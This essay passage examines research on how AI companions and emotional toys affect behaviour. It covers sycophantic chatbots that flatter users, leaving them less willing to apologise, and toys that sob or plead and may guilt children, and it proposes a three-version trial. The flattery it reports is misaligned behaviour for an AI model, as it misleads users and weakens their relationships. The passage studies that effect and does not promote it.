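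The closest evidence concerns adults who talked to flattering chatbots. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports that these people were less likely to apologise or make amends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a version of the experiment with live conversations, in which each participant spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own life. The comparison chatbot was instructed to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, while staying polite, so some of the gap may come from that chatbot making people more apologetic.

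Those chatbots were also taking sides in a quarrel with somebody else, which differs from forgiving an insult to themselves. Many children have a grandparent who forgives them everything, and they still learn that their classmates won't. The children who said "bungo" to their mothers and not to a stranger made the same kind of distinction. An endlessly forgiving companion is a bigger concern when a child spends more time with it than with other children.

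A companion that begs can instead make a child feel guilty when nobody has been hurt. The guilt may also affect gentle children more than those who mistreat the machine. Few of the children in the anger experiment felt sorry for the robots they had been blocking, but a child who drops a bear by accident and hears it sob could be upset all evening. Nobody has measured how long such guilt lasts, or whether children who discover that the sobbing was fake then take real sobbing less seriously.

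Machines that display emotion might even lower people's regard for each other. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes experiments by Kim and McGill in which adults who had watched robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more willing to accept inhumane working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. Kim and McGill's explanation is that seeing humanlike machines makes people seem more like machines. Another of their studies found the reverse effect, so this depends on the circumstances, and adults' opinions about workers' meals are very different from how children treat each other. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a more emotional toy will automatically make a child more caring.

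Researchers couldn't ethically tell children to mistreat a toy for a year, but they could vary how the toy responds when children mistreat it unprompted. They could give families one of three versions of the same companion: one that forgives everything, one that pleads and one that sets limits. Teachers who didn't know which version a child had could rate the child's behaviour towards classmates before and after. Comparing just two versions would take about 2,200 children if the effect were as weak as the sceptics' estimate for video games. Toymakers can currently sell any of these versions without testing it on children, but Guingrich and Graziano have proposed an agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to test the psychological effects of AI before companies release it.
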